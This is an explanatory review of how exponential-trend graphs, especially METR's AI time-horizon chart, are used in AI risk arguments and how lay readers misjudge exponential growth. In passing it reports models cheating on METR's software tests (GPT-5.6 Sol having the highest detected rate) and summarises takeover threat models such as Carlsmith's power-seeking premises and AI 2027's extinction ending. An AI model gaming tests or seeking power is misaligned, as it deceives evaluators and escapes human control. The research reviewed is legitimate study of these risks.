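# How exponential-trend graphs affect lay readers of AI risk arguments

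## Exponential curves and the argument from trend to AI risk

An exponential-trend graph plots a quantity that grows by the same factor in each equal period, and often extends the curve past the last measurement. Many texts that warn about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on such a graph. They argue that some measure of AI has doubled at a steady rate, that this trend will continue, and that within a few years AI will have abilities that people may be unable to control. Researchers in psychology and survey methods have partly studied how these graphs affect lay readers, meaning those with no professional training in AI or forecasting. No published experiment seems to have varied only the graph in a text about AI risk, so the evidence comes partly from tests of whole essays and arguments about AI, and partly from studies of growth and charts in other subjects.

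### Exponential growth and chart axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by a constant factor in each equal period. The usual formula is

y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/T)

where y0 is the quantity at time zero, t is the time that has passed and T is the doubling time, the time the quantity takes to double. After one doubling time it stands at twice y0, after two at four times, after ten at 1,024 times.

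In everyday speech "exponential" often means "very fast", but a quantity grows exponentially if it keeps doubling in the same amount of time, however long that is. Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy in January 2018, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent a year. The balance grows exponentially and takes about 70 years to double. Computing power has also grown exponentially, doubling every 18 months, and over several decades it rose roughly ten-billion-fold.

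On a linear axis, equal distances represent equal amounts, so the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 90 to 100. Exponential growth on such an axis stays near the bottom of the chart and then climbs steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Taking logarithms of the formula gives log2 y(t) = log2 y0 + t/T, which is a straight line with slope 1/T, so a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A logarithmic axis also helps identify faster-than-exponential growth. Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out that both kinds of growth shoot upwards on a linear chart, but on a logarithmic one the faster kind curves up from the straight line.

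People tend to underestimate exponential growth and perceive it as linear. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues, 2023) calls this exponential growth bias.

### The bend in the curve

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 32 after five years and 1,024 after ten. On a linear chart, the first five years therefore lie in the bottom 3 per cent of the picture. The line looks flat, bends, and then rises almost vertically. A reader could easily mistake the bend for a moment when growth took off.

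Suppose someone had drawn a ten-year chart of the same quantity five years earlier. It would run from year −5 to year 5, and its vertical axis would stop at 32.

| Place on the chart | Years 0 to 10 | Years −5 to 5 | Share of the chart's height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 1 | 1/32 | 0.1% |
| Midpoint | 32 | 1 | 3% |
| Two years before the right edge | 256 | 8 | 25% |
| One year before the right edge | 512 | 16 | 50% |
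| Right edge | 1,024 | 32 | 100% |

The two curves have exactly the same shape, but the steep part of the older chart falls just before year five, in the stretch that looks flat on the newer one. The shapes match because shifting an exponential in time has the same effect as multiplying it by a constant: y(t + s) = 2^(s/T) · y(t). Moving the window five years later multiplies every value by 32, and scaling the vertical axis to fit the data cancels that factor.

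The match is exact only if both charts cover the same length of time. A chart that shows only years 0 to 5 of the original contains five doublings instead of ten, and its curve reaches about 18 per cent of its full height by the midpoint. With n doublings, the height at the midpoint is 2^(−n/2) of the full height. Whoever draws the chart can therefore make the bend look sharper by including more history, without changing any data.

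Writers on technology call the bend the "knee" of the curve. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the term in *The Singularity Is Near*, his 2005 book forecasting explosive growth in machine intelligence. The physicist Theodore Modis objected in *The Singularity Myth* (2006), where he drew one exponential at four different vertical scales and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Steve Jurvetson had made a similar observation in a comment reproduced in the blog post *Singularity is near* (2005), saying that if the data were plotted again in five years, the knee would have moved forward five years. The writer Kevin Kelly concluded in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, on The Technium, that a takeoff seems imminent from any point on an exponential curve.

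Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, granted that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" but denied that this made the forecast meaningless. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the internet grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, and although the curve looked identical, the consequences were far larger.

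The bend depends on the range of the chart. The absolute level can still matter a great deal, but the curve's shape doesn't show which level matters. Kelly later came close to this position when he agreed with a reader that abrupt changes can occur even where no point on the curve is special, and added that one could come "any day now".

### The steps from curve to concern

The blogger Scott Alexander drew the argument from trend in its barest form in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*: a rising line of AI capability, and above it a level marked "High" that the line seems about to reach. To get from that picture to concern about AI risk, a reader has to accept five claims:

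1. The measured quantity stands for general ability.
2. The trend continues.
3. It reaches a dangerous level soon.
4. People would find systems at that level hard to control.
5. The resulting harm would be severe.

A trend graph is direct evidence about what has grown, whether the growth will continue, and when it will reach a given level. Whether people will be able to control AI systems, and whether those systems will cause harm, must be argued separately. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives one of the most careful versions of the argument for AI risk, in six premises that each assume the ones before. The premises are that (1) by 2070, people will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) systems that do not seek power in unintended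 ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power with very damaging effects; (5) this will grow into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all of humanity; and (6) that outcome will be an existential catastrophe. Only the first premise concerns a date, and Carlsmith noted that his main arguments do not require a particular one. He estimated the probability that all six premises are true at about 5 per cent in 2021 and at over 10 per cent a year later.

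Because the claims build on one another, their probabilities multiply, which limits how much a graph can raise a consistent reader's estimate of the risk. A reader who gives each of the five claims a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about 33 per cent. If a graph made this reader certain of the three claims about the trend, the total would rise to 64 per cent. For a reader who gives the claims about control and harm only 10 per cent each, the total cannot exceed 1 per cent, however good the graph is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that getting from extrapolation (extending a trend beyond the data) to an existential outcome requires further assumptions. It also distinguishes testing whether a system has a dangerous capability from testing its propensity to use that capability harmfully.

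The speed of AI progress can still affect control indirectly, because faster progress leaves less time to work out safeguards, but a writer has to make that argument separately in the text.

#### Does the quantity stand for ability?

Some texts assume that a trend in one measure of AI performance holds for capability in general. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) starts from a seven-month doubling in the difficulty of tasks that AI models complete with 80 per cent success, and concludes that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable" as today. The arithmetic is correct, since six years contain a little over ten doublings, or a factor of about 1,250. But that factor applies to task difficulty, and the paper gives no argument for extending it to capability in general.

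The choice of scale alone can determine whether progress looks exponential. Felten showed this with chess in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). Elo ratings are defined so that a player rated 100 points above an opponent is expected to score 64 per cent in games between them. The ratings of the best computers rose in a nearly straight line for over thirty years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. Exponentiating the ratings, and comparing players by ratio instead of difference, turns that line into an exponential curve without changing the prediction for any game. Felten thought Elo was the more natural scale, partly because chess officials use it to divide players into classes of equal width. One commenter replied that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten partly agreed about chess but argued that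 error rate is a clear natural measure for other tasks, such as image recognition.

Using familiar units does not remove the problem. The research non-profit METR measures AI models by their time horizon, which is how long a task takes skilled humans when a model can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50 per cent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold and cover the same distance on a logarithmic axis. They did not dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, and they found that human time predicts AI success well across METR's software tasks as a whole.

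#### Will the trend continue?

The usual objection is that exponential growth in the real world turns into an S-curve, such as a logistic curve, which starts almost exponentially and then flattens towards a ceiling. The two are very hard to tell apart early on. A logistic curve at 5 per cent of its ceiling is only 5 per cent below the exponential that matches its start, a gap that noisy measurements easily hide.

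Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's figures for 15 leading models and found that growth had stopped accelerating in June 2025, eight months before they published. They suggested that if overall ability is the product of several technologies, each with its own S-curve, the total can look exponential while new technologies keep arriving and level off when they stop. They did not claim to have refuted the exponential, and accepted that data alone cannot rule out either an exponential or an S-curve. According to Astral Codex Ten, the next model released scored above their projection. That counts against the curve they fitted, but an S-curve with a higher or later ceiling remains possible.

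Alexander accepts that every exponential ends, but argues that forecasters keep predicting the end too early, as they did for years with solar power. Where nobody understands the process, he proposes "Lindy's Law" as a default, which is to expect a trend to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Counting from 2019, he gives the AI trend a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years (one minus 7/9). The rule is only as reliable as its assumption that nobody understands the process, and Alexander himself would prefer a model of the causes.

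Skeptics have asked for such a model too. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that the case for AI systems improving themselves to far beyond human intelligence rests on growth assumptions without enough support. Felten's chess example shows how such assumptions could fail. If the rate of improvement in machine intelligence rises only with the logarithm of that intelligence, growth is barely faster than linear.

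#### Where is the dangerous level?

Someone has to choose where to draw the line marked "High", because the data do not determine its position. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) argues that AI could threaten human existence without reaching "human-level" ability, so a line at the human level may be too high. It may also be too low, or the measured quantity may have no such threshold. Felten observed that the ten-billion-fold rise in computing power changed society gradually.

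When growth is exponential, a reader who accepts the measure and the trend can misjudge the dangerous level by a wide margin and still be only slightly wrong about the date. If that level is ten times higher than a writer supposes, the curve reaches it 3.3 doubling times later, which is just under two years at a doubling time of seven months. The argument therefore depends mainly on the trend continuing.

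### Four outcomes

Tests of AI risk texts can measure quite different changes in a reader:

- Belief about the speed of progress is a view of how fast AI is improving or when it will reach some level.
- Belief about risk is a view of how likely a harm is. Its best-known form is p(doom), a person's stated probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control.
- Concern is how worried a person says they are about AI risk, as distinct from how likely they think a harm is.
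- Support for action is approval of a measure such as regulation or a pause in development, or willingness to do something to bring it about.

A text may change one of these without changing the others. Kurzweil expected explosive progress by the 2040s and looked forward to it, and The Technium describes believers who hoped to live long enough to become immortal. Carlsmith's argument for risk does not depend on a date, so a reader could accept it without changing their forecast of AI progress.

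Some people do connect the pace of AI progress with the risk of catastrophe. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a catalogue of the reasoning behind opposing opinions on AI risk, records an argument that an AI catastrophe is "not imminent or credible" because progress is narrow and gradual. Slow progress is a reason to think a catastrophe is not imminent, but a much weaker reason to think one is not credible. Still, a person who reasons this way might revise both views after seeing a steep curve.

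Concern about AI also doesn't always match support for action. A worried reader may oppose a national pause because rival countries would carry on, while someone with no such worry may still favour strict rules on AI to protect privacy or jobs. An essay may bring a reader's expected date for advanced AI forward by ten years without changing their p(doom), their worry or their vote, so a survey needs a separate question for each.

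## The growth graphs that AI risk writing uses

### Kurzweil's and Urban's curves

Kurzweil's essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) set a pattern that many later texts followed. Its central chart uses a logarithmic axis to show how many calculations per second $1,000 could buy over the 20th century. It covers machines from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The line bends upwards even on that axis, and Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself rising. He then extended the curve through the 21st century and marked four levels on it: the computing power of an insect brain, a mouse brain, a human brain and all human brains combined. He projected that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023 and of all human brains around 2049.

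This chart plots prices, but Kurzweil asked readers to conclude from it that machines would overtake human intelligence and that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. Those conclusions also depend on his estimate that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second and on his expectation that the software for intelligence would arrive along with the hardware.

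Tim Urban brought the idea to a wide audience in *The AI Revolution*, a two-part essay published on his blog Wait But Why in January 2015. It opens with a drawing of a stick figure on a curve, just before the line turns almost vertical. The axes are labelled "time" and "human progress", with no units or data. A second drawing shows only the part of the curve behind the figure, which is nearly flat. Urban wanted readers to infer that people can be close to enormous change without noticing it. He proposed a half-joking unit of progress, the amount of change that would shock a time traveller to death. He estimated that this much change took over 100,000 years among hunter-gatherers, about 12,000 years once farming had begun, and only a couple of centuries after the Industrial Revolution.

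Readers cannot check such a curve against evidence, because it has no stated doubling time. Where an exponential appears to bend depends on the range of the chart, so placing the figure just before the bend assumes what the essay is meant to show. Scott Alexander later tested the essay on readers in a 2016 experiment.

In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a graph of this kind on X under the words "AI is a supersonic tsunami". It had dates from July 2023 to July 2026, bars that grew over time and no vertical axis. Matt Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, wondered whether it showed AI spending, data-centre investment or a test of capabilities.

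### How METR builds a point on its graph

METR's time-horizon graph, which first appeared in March 2025, has units and data. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, it has caught more public attention than any other data on AI. The first version covered 13 models and 170 tasks, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported, and the horizon doubled about every seven months.

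Each point starts with a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whose results a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates. It then runs the AI model six times on each task, and people review the runs in which the model may have cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the probability of success, p, for a task of any length:

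p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80 per cent horizon, h · 4^(−1/β), which is always shorter than the 50 per cent horizon, h. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report that the forum user tdo (2025) cited in *tdko's Shortform*. These values imply a β of about 0.8.

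METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but on a linear axis they form the "line swooshing upward" that Derek Thompson (2026) described in *The Most Important Chart in AI Is Also the Most Misunderstood*.

### Texts built on the trend

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, extends METR's trend but assumes that each doubling takes less time than the one before, which makes the growth faster than exponential. On that assumption, by March 2027 AI could complete, with 80 per cent reliability, software tasks that take people years. In the story, AI then automates AI research, and humans go extinct in one of the two endings.

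This type of curve is very sensitive to its assumptions. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each takes only 5 per cent less time, this happens after 80 months. One of the original METR paper's main authors made the same point in a note for METR nine months after the paper appeared. He wrote that in the forecasters' own model, this setting alone can move the arrival of the first automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

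Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur, described the trend in words in *Something Big Is Happening*, an essay that spread widely in February 2026. He compared the moment to February 2020, when few people were paying attention to Covid-19. He cited METR's figure of nearly five hours for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, and told readers to expect AI that works independently for days within a year and for weeks within two. He warned mainly about jobs. He did not mention that the five-hour figure is for tasks the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

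Benjamin Todd, in *the most important graph in ai right*, was more careful about present limits, granting that most valuable work is ill-defined, depends on context and runs over days or weeks, and that current AI does it badly. He then argued that the time-horizon graph suggests this is about to change. But long tasks can be well defined. METR's longest tasks still come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so a rising horizon is weak evidence that AI is getting better at working out what needs doing or at coordinating with colleagues.

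80,000 Hours' recent *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* also argues from a graph, in this case from a change in slope. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and found that the line through its models' test scores had become about twice as steep around October 2025. 80,000 Hours warns that each faster round of development leaves less time to verify that the next model is safe. Many trend graphs lack this link between speed and control. The size of the speed-up is still uncertain, with METR's range running from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning about its cause.

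### From task length to "5000 times more capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* projects that by 2030 AI will be "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4" and 200 times more capable than GPT-5. Its chart compares models with GPT-4, on a logarithmic axis, by the difficulty of the tasks they complete with 80 per cent success.

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. If the length of the software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will have doubled about 12.3 times by May 2030, making it roughly 5,000 times GPT-4's. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives GPT-4's task length as 4 minutes at METR's usual 50 per cent success rate. Multiplying that by 5,000 gives 333 hours, or about two months of work. The trend therefore supports a forecast that AI in 2030 will complete two-month software tasks about as often as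 GPT-4 completed four-minute ones.

That would be a remarkable change, but "5000 times more capable" does not describe it. By the same reasoning, an engineer who can complete a 2,000-hour project is 2,000 times as capable as a colleague who can only manage one-hour jobs. The paper's own figures vary widely with the measure used. By its projection, GPT-5 is 25 times as capable as GPT-4 (5,000 divided by 200), but on a framework it cites covering ten cognitive domains, GPT-4 scores 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, a factor of about two. The paper adds that whether the trend applies to real-world tasks "remains to be seen". That is a fair caveat, but it does not address the assumption that capability grows in proportion to task length.

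### Common misreadings

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told the magazine in February 2026 that there are "a bunch of ways that people are reading too much into the graph", as Thompson reported. The Star found that technology optimists cite the chart as proof that human-level AI is close, and people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of coming catastrophe, although it measures neither.

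A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people five hours, but it can be misread as five hours of unsupervised AI work. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI can also run for much longer than its horizon. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said in late 2025 that Claude could work on its own for more than 30 hours. METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was about five hours. Shumer confuses the horizon with running time in forecasting that AI will work independently for days.

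Another mistake is to take the graph as covering all work. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus objected that social media posts extended the original study's software results to tasks in general, which the study itself did not do. METR later tested other fields and found that horizons grew exponentially there too, but their lengths differed widely. For tasks that require using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, according to a note written for METR. At a seven-month doubling time, that gap is three to four years of progress. The same note gives a horizon of about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on making coffee.

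Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained that many readers had taken the original study to confirm that AI able to replace most workers would arrive within five years. It argued that the study had little bearing on that prediction and even gave evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a manager can hand every two-hour task to AI. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR timed people who were new to the material, so the comparison is between AI and a new employee or a freelancer. Some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time. According to the author's note, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take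 over, because failures on longer tasks are more complicated and take people longer to fix.

### Are the human times good enough?

Nathan Witkin went much further in *Against the METR graph*, published in the newsletter Transformer, arguing that nobody can draw meaningful conclusions from the graph. He mainly criticised the human times on its vertical axis. METR found the engineers it timed mainly through its employees' professional contacts, and they supplied about three successful attempts per task for the set of tasks that dominates the graph. METR paid them by the hour and gave a speed bonus only to the fastest person on each task. When METR compared such testers with its own engineers on problems from its own code, its engineers were 5 to 18 times faster. Witkin also pointed out that solutions to perhaps a third of the tasks were public, so models may have seen them in training, and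 that no model in the original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half of the tasks. METR did not comment before publication.

These are serious problems for any single value on the graph, but they matter less for the doubling time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the whole line shifts without changing slope. Witkin replied that the errors are probably uneven, because a specialist might save far more time on a long task than on a short one. That would make the true slope shallower.

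A rough calculation shows how much overestimated task times would change the doubling time. The note for METR puts the range of task lengths at about 10,000-fold. If the times are right for the shortest tasks and five times too long for the longest, with the error growing evenly along the logarithmic axis, the true range is 2,000-fold and a doubling time of seven months becomes 8.5 months. If the times for the longest tasks are eighteen times too long, it becomes about ten months, which is still exponential growth. Witkin's criticism is therefore a serious objection to statements about what takes "humans" five hours, but a much weaker objection to the long-run trend.

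The estimate of the recent acceleration is more vulnerable to error because it depends on the longest tasks. The author's note reports a similar concern from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, who pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human completion times. If METR's estimates of those times are systematically wrong, it may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

### The S-curve dispute

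Ge and colleagues, who dated the end of accelerating growth to June 2025, used the same horizons as METR but fitted them differently. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a doubling from one minute to two counts as much as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the horizons themselves, which gives the most recent models far more influence. By their measure, the S-curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledged that this comparison was unfair because METR had minimised a different error.

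Their curve implies a low ceiling, since an S-curve of this kind is at half its ceiling when growth stops accelerating. tdo gives 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released that July. Doubling those times would put the ceiling between three and four hours. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, which was not in their data, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, and according to Lee even the lower end of its margin was 5 hours, which is hard to reconcile with a ceiling of three to four hours.

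The same paper contains a second model that is harder to test against the 2026 releases. It multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning, and puts the reasoning curve's turning point in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

METR has addressed S-curves in general without naming this paper. It says an S-curve fits poorly because the data show no slowdown, and that when only the early part of such a curve is visible, small differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of its ceiling.

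### Extrapolating to a month of work

METR's original paper extended the trend to a horizon of 167 hours, one month of human work, and dated this between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae reported. Starting from a newer model gives an earlier date. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR gave Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. A work month is 10,020 minutes, 31.3 times as long, so the horizon has to double about five times to reach it (log2(31.3) ≈ 4.97). How long that takes depends on which years of data are used to fit the trend.

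| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Time needed | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | 442 days | February 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | 651 days | September 2027 |
| 2019 | 196 days | 974 days | July 2028 |

The choice of period moves the date by 17 months, although all three rows start from the same model and assume exponential growth.

The starting value has changed too. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, Thompson cited METR's February estimate of more than 14 hours, while Lee, writing in April, gave 12. After a 20 per cent cut, the extrapolation needs about a third of a doubling more to reach the same horizon, which adds between one and two months.

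A larger difficulty is that METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. Since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In June METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard set-up. Depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, the model's result ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270, and METR considered none of these values reliable. The range covers about 4.6 doublings, nearly as many as the whole extrapolation to a work month.

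*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026. The new set adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Hamza Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reported that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

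These second-hand figures allow a rough check of the three trends in the table. For early September 2026, when OpenAI began to release Astra, the trends predict horizons of about 48, 24 and 15 hours. The reported horizon of a 40-hour work week is closest to the fastest trend, although the new tasks make the comparison inexact. Two more doublings at the reported rate would bring the horizon to a work month in about April 2027. The figures do not yet show the levelling-off in the second model of Ge and colleagues, but it was due to begin only a few months ago.

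Progress looks weaker where success is harder to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google and found that the tasks AI could complete in real research work were much shorter than the charts imply. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that AI could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's graph had projected.

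## How people misjudge exponential growth

A reader who accepts METR's trend still has to work out where it leads, and most people underestimate exponential growth. Psychologists have studied this error, called exponential growth bias, since the 1970s, usually by showing people the start of an exponential series and asking them to estimate a later value. The underestimates are large, but their effect on readers of AI warnings is much less certain.

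### The first experiments

In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on how people misjudge exponential growth. In one task of this kind, people see the yearly values 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 and estimate the value five years after the last. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the experiment's participants gave less than half of the correct answer and two-thirds gave less than a tenth, which for this series is about 2,200.

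Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people answer as if it multiplied by

k · e^(βb)

where β is the share of the exponent that they take into account and k reflects their general willingness to give large numbers. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and at only 0.04 for most who saw a graph. The graph therefore made the error worse. For the series above, b is 1, and a person whose k is also 1 would give these answers:

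| Way of extending 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 | Value five years later |
|---|---|
| Correct growth | 22,026 |
| Straight line through the last two values | 613 |
| Estimate from numbers (β = 0.20) | about 400 |
| Estimate from a graph (β = 0.04) | about 180 |

k varied a lot from person to person, so many answers were higher than this. But the usual summary that people "think linearly" can understate the problem, because both estimates in the table fall below a straight line.

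Timmers and Wagenaar suspected that people judge growth by the differences between successive values instead of their ratios, and that the correct answer lies too far outside the range of values people have seen. They tested this by reversing the series. A series that falls from 22,026 to 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403 will reach 3 after another five years, and most people find that easier to believe than a rise to 22,026 by the same factor. When 35 students extended falling series by intuition, with 30 seconds for each, the median β rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter of the students answered about correctly.

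Graphs showed a smaller improvement. In a second experiment, 27 students judged which of two curves would reach the edge of the chart first, when both would reach it at the same moment. In 67 per cent of the comparisons, they chose the curve whose steepest part was already visible, whereas the steepest part of a rising exponential is still to come.

Showing more data points does not help people extrapolate exponential growth either. In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers gave 128 psychology students the same stretch of growth as three, five or seven numbers. Students who saw seven numbers gave estimates about a third as high as those who saw three. Extra values make each step smaller, so growth looks gentler. Wagenaar and Timmers had earlier seen the same effect when they presented growth without numbers. Adding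 more AI models to a trend graph may therefore improve the estimate of the trend but lead readers to expect less growth.

### Later tests with graphs and real data

Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend linear and exponential trends in scatterplots by pointing to a position or naming a number. People extended linear trends precisely and with little bias, but underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy. Sometimes they seemed to see it as quadratic, meaning that it speeds up by a constant amount at each step. People who make this mistake notice the acceleration but can still greatly underestimate later values. For example, a quadratic curve through 3, 20 and 148 reaches 737 after two more steps, less than a tenth of the roughly 8,100 that an exponential reaches.

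The bias was smaller when the curve had no noise, when the vertical axis was logarithmic and when people knew more mathematics. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, which reports an experiment with 122 participants, also found that forecasts were close to the target when the axis was logarithmic. METR's data points are noisy, so plotting them on a linear axis produces the kind of chart that people extrapolate poorly.

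People also underestimate real growth when they have money at stake. In March 2020, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar showed online workers from 43 countries three weekly totals of Covid-19 cases and paid them extra for accurate forecasts of the next two weeks (*Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, 2020). For outbreaks at an early stage, the median forecast for the second week was 1,081 cases and the actual average was 9,189. For outbreaks at a later stage, the figures were 18,000 and 55,934. The median forecasts curved upwards, but less than the data did. As in 1975, people did better with plain numbers than with a graph.

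People's bias also depends on how the growth is described. In *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021), people who were given a doubling time showed much less bias than people who were given the same growth as a rate. Writers on AI usually quote doubling times, so their readers may misjudge growth less than people who are given an interest rate.

### A scale from linear to correct growth

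The economists Levy and Tasoff (2012), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, proposed a model in which a single number, α, measures how well a person understands compounding. The person behaves as if a share α of the interest earned further interest and the rest sat idle. If an amount P grows at rate i for T periods, that person expects it to become

P · [(1 + αi)^T + (1 − α)iT]

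At α = 1 the second term disappears and the formula gives correct compound growth, P(1 + i)^T. At α = 0 it gives linear growth, P(1 + iT). Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula cannot represent purely linear judgement, and it implies an error after the first period, before any compounding.

Growth of 100 per cent per period means that the quantity doubles each time. Starting from 1, with i = 1 and T = 10, the model gives these values:

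| α | Expected value after ten periods |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 17 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.75 | 272 |
| 0.9 | 614 |
| 1 | 1,024 |

Even a person who neglects only a tenth of the compounding ends up 40 per cent too low.

Levy and Tasoff estimated α, which is 0 for people who treat exponential growth as linear and 1 for people who perceive it correctly, by asking a representative sample of Americans financial questions. They paid participants for accuracy and let them use calculators. The median α was 0.53, about a third of the sample had an α of 0, and 96 per cent were below 1. Neither age nor education made a difference to α. In a laboratory experiment, people's errors cost them an average of $13.94, but they would pay only $5.76 for the correct answer, so most had little idea how wrong they were.

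Someone with the median α would expect ten doublings to multiply a quantity by about 75 instead of 1,024. The error looks smaller when the question is about dates, because the same person would expect 1,024-fold growth to take about 16 doubling periods instead of ten. At METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the difference is a little under four years, which matters a great deal to an argument that dangerous AI is close. These figures are only illustrative, since Levy and Tasoff measured α with questions about savings and interest.

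### Trend damping

Exponential growth bias is closely related to trend damping, in which people extending a trend by eye tend to make it flatter than the data imply, whether it is rising or falling. Forecasting studies have found damping even in linear trends, which is hard to reconcile with the accurate linear forecasts that Ciccione and colleagues recorded.

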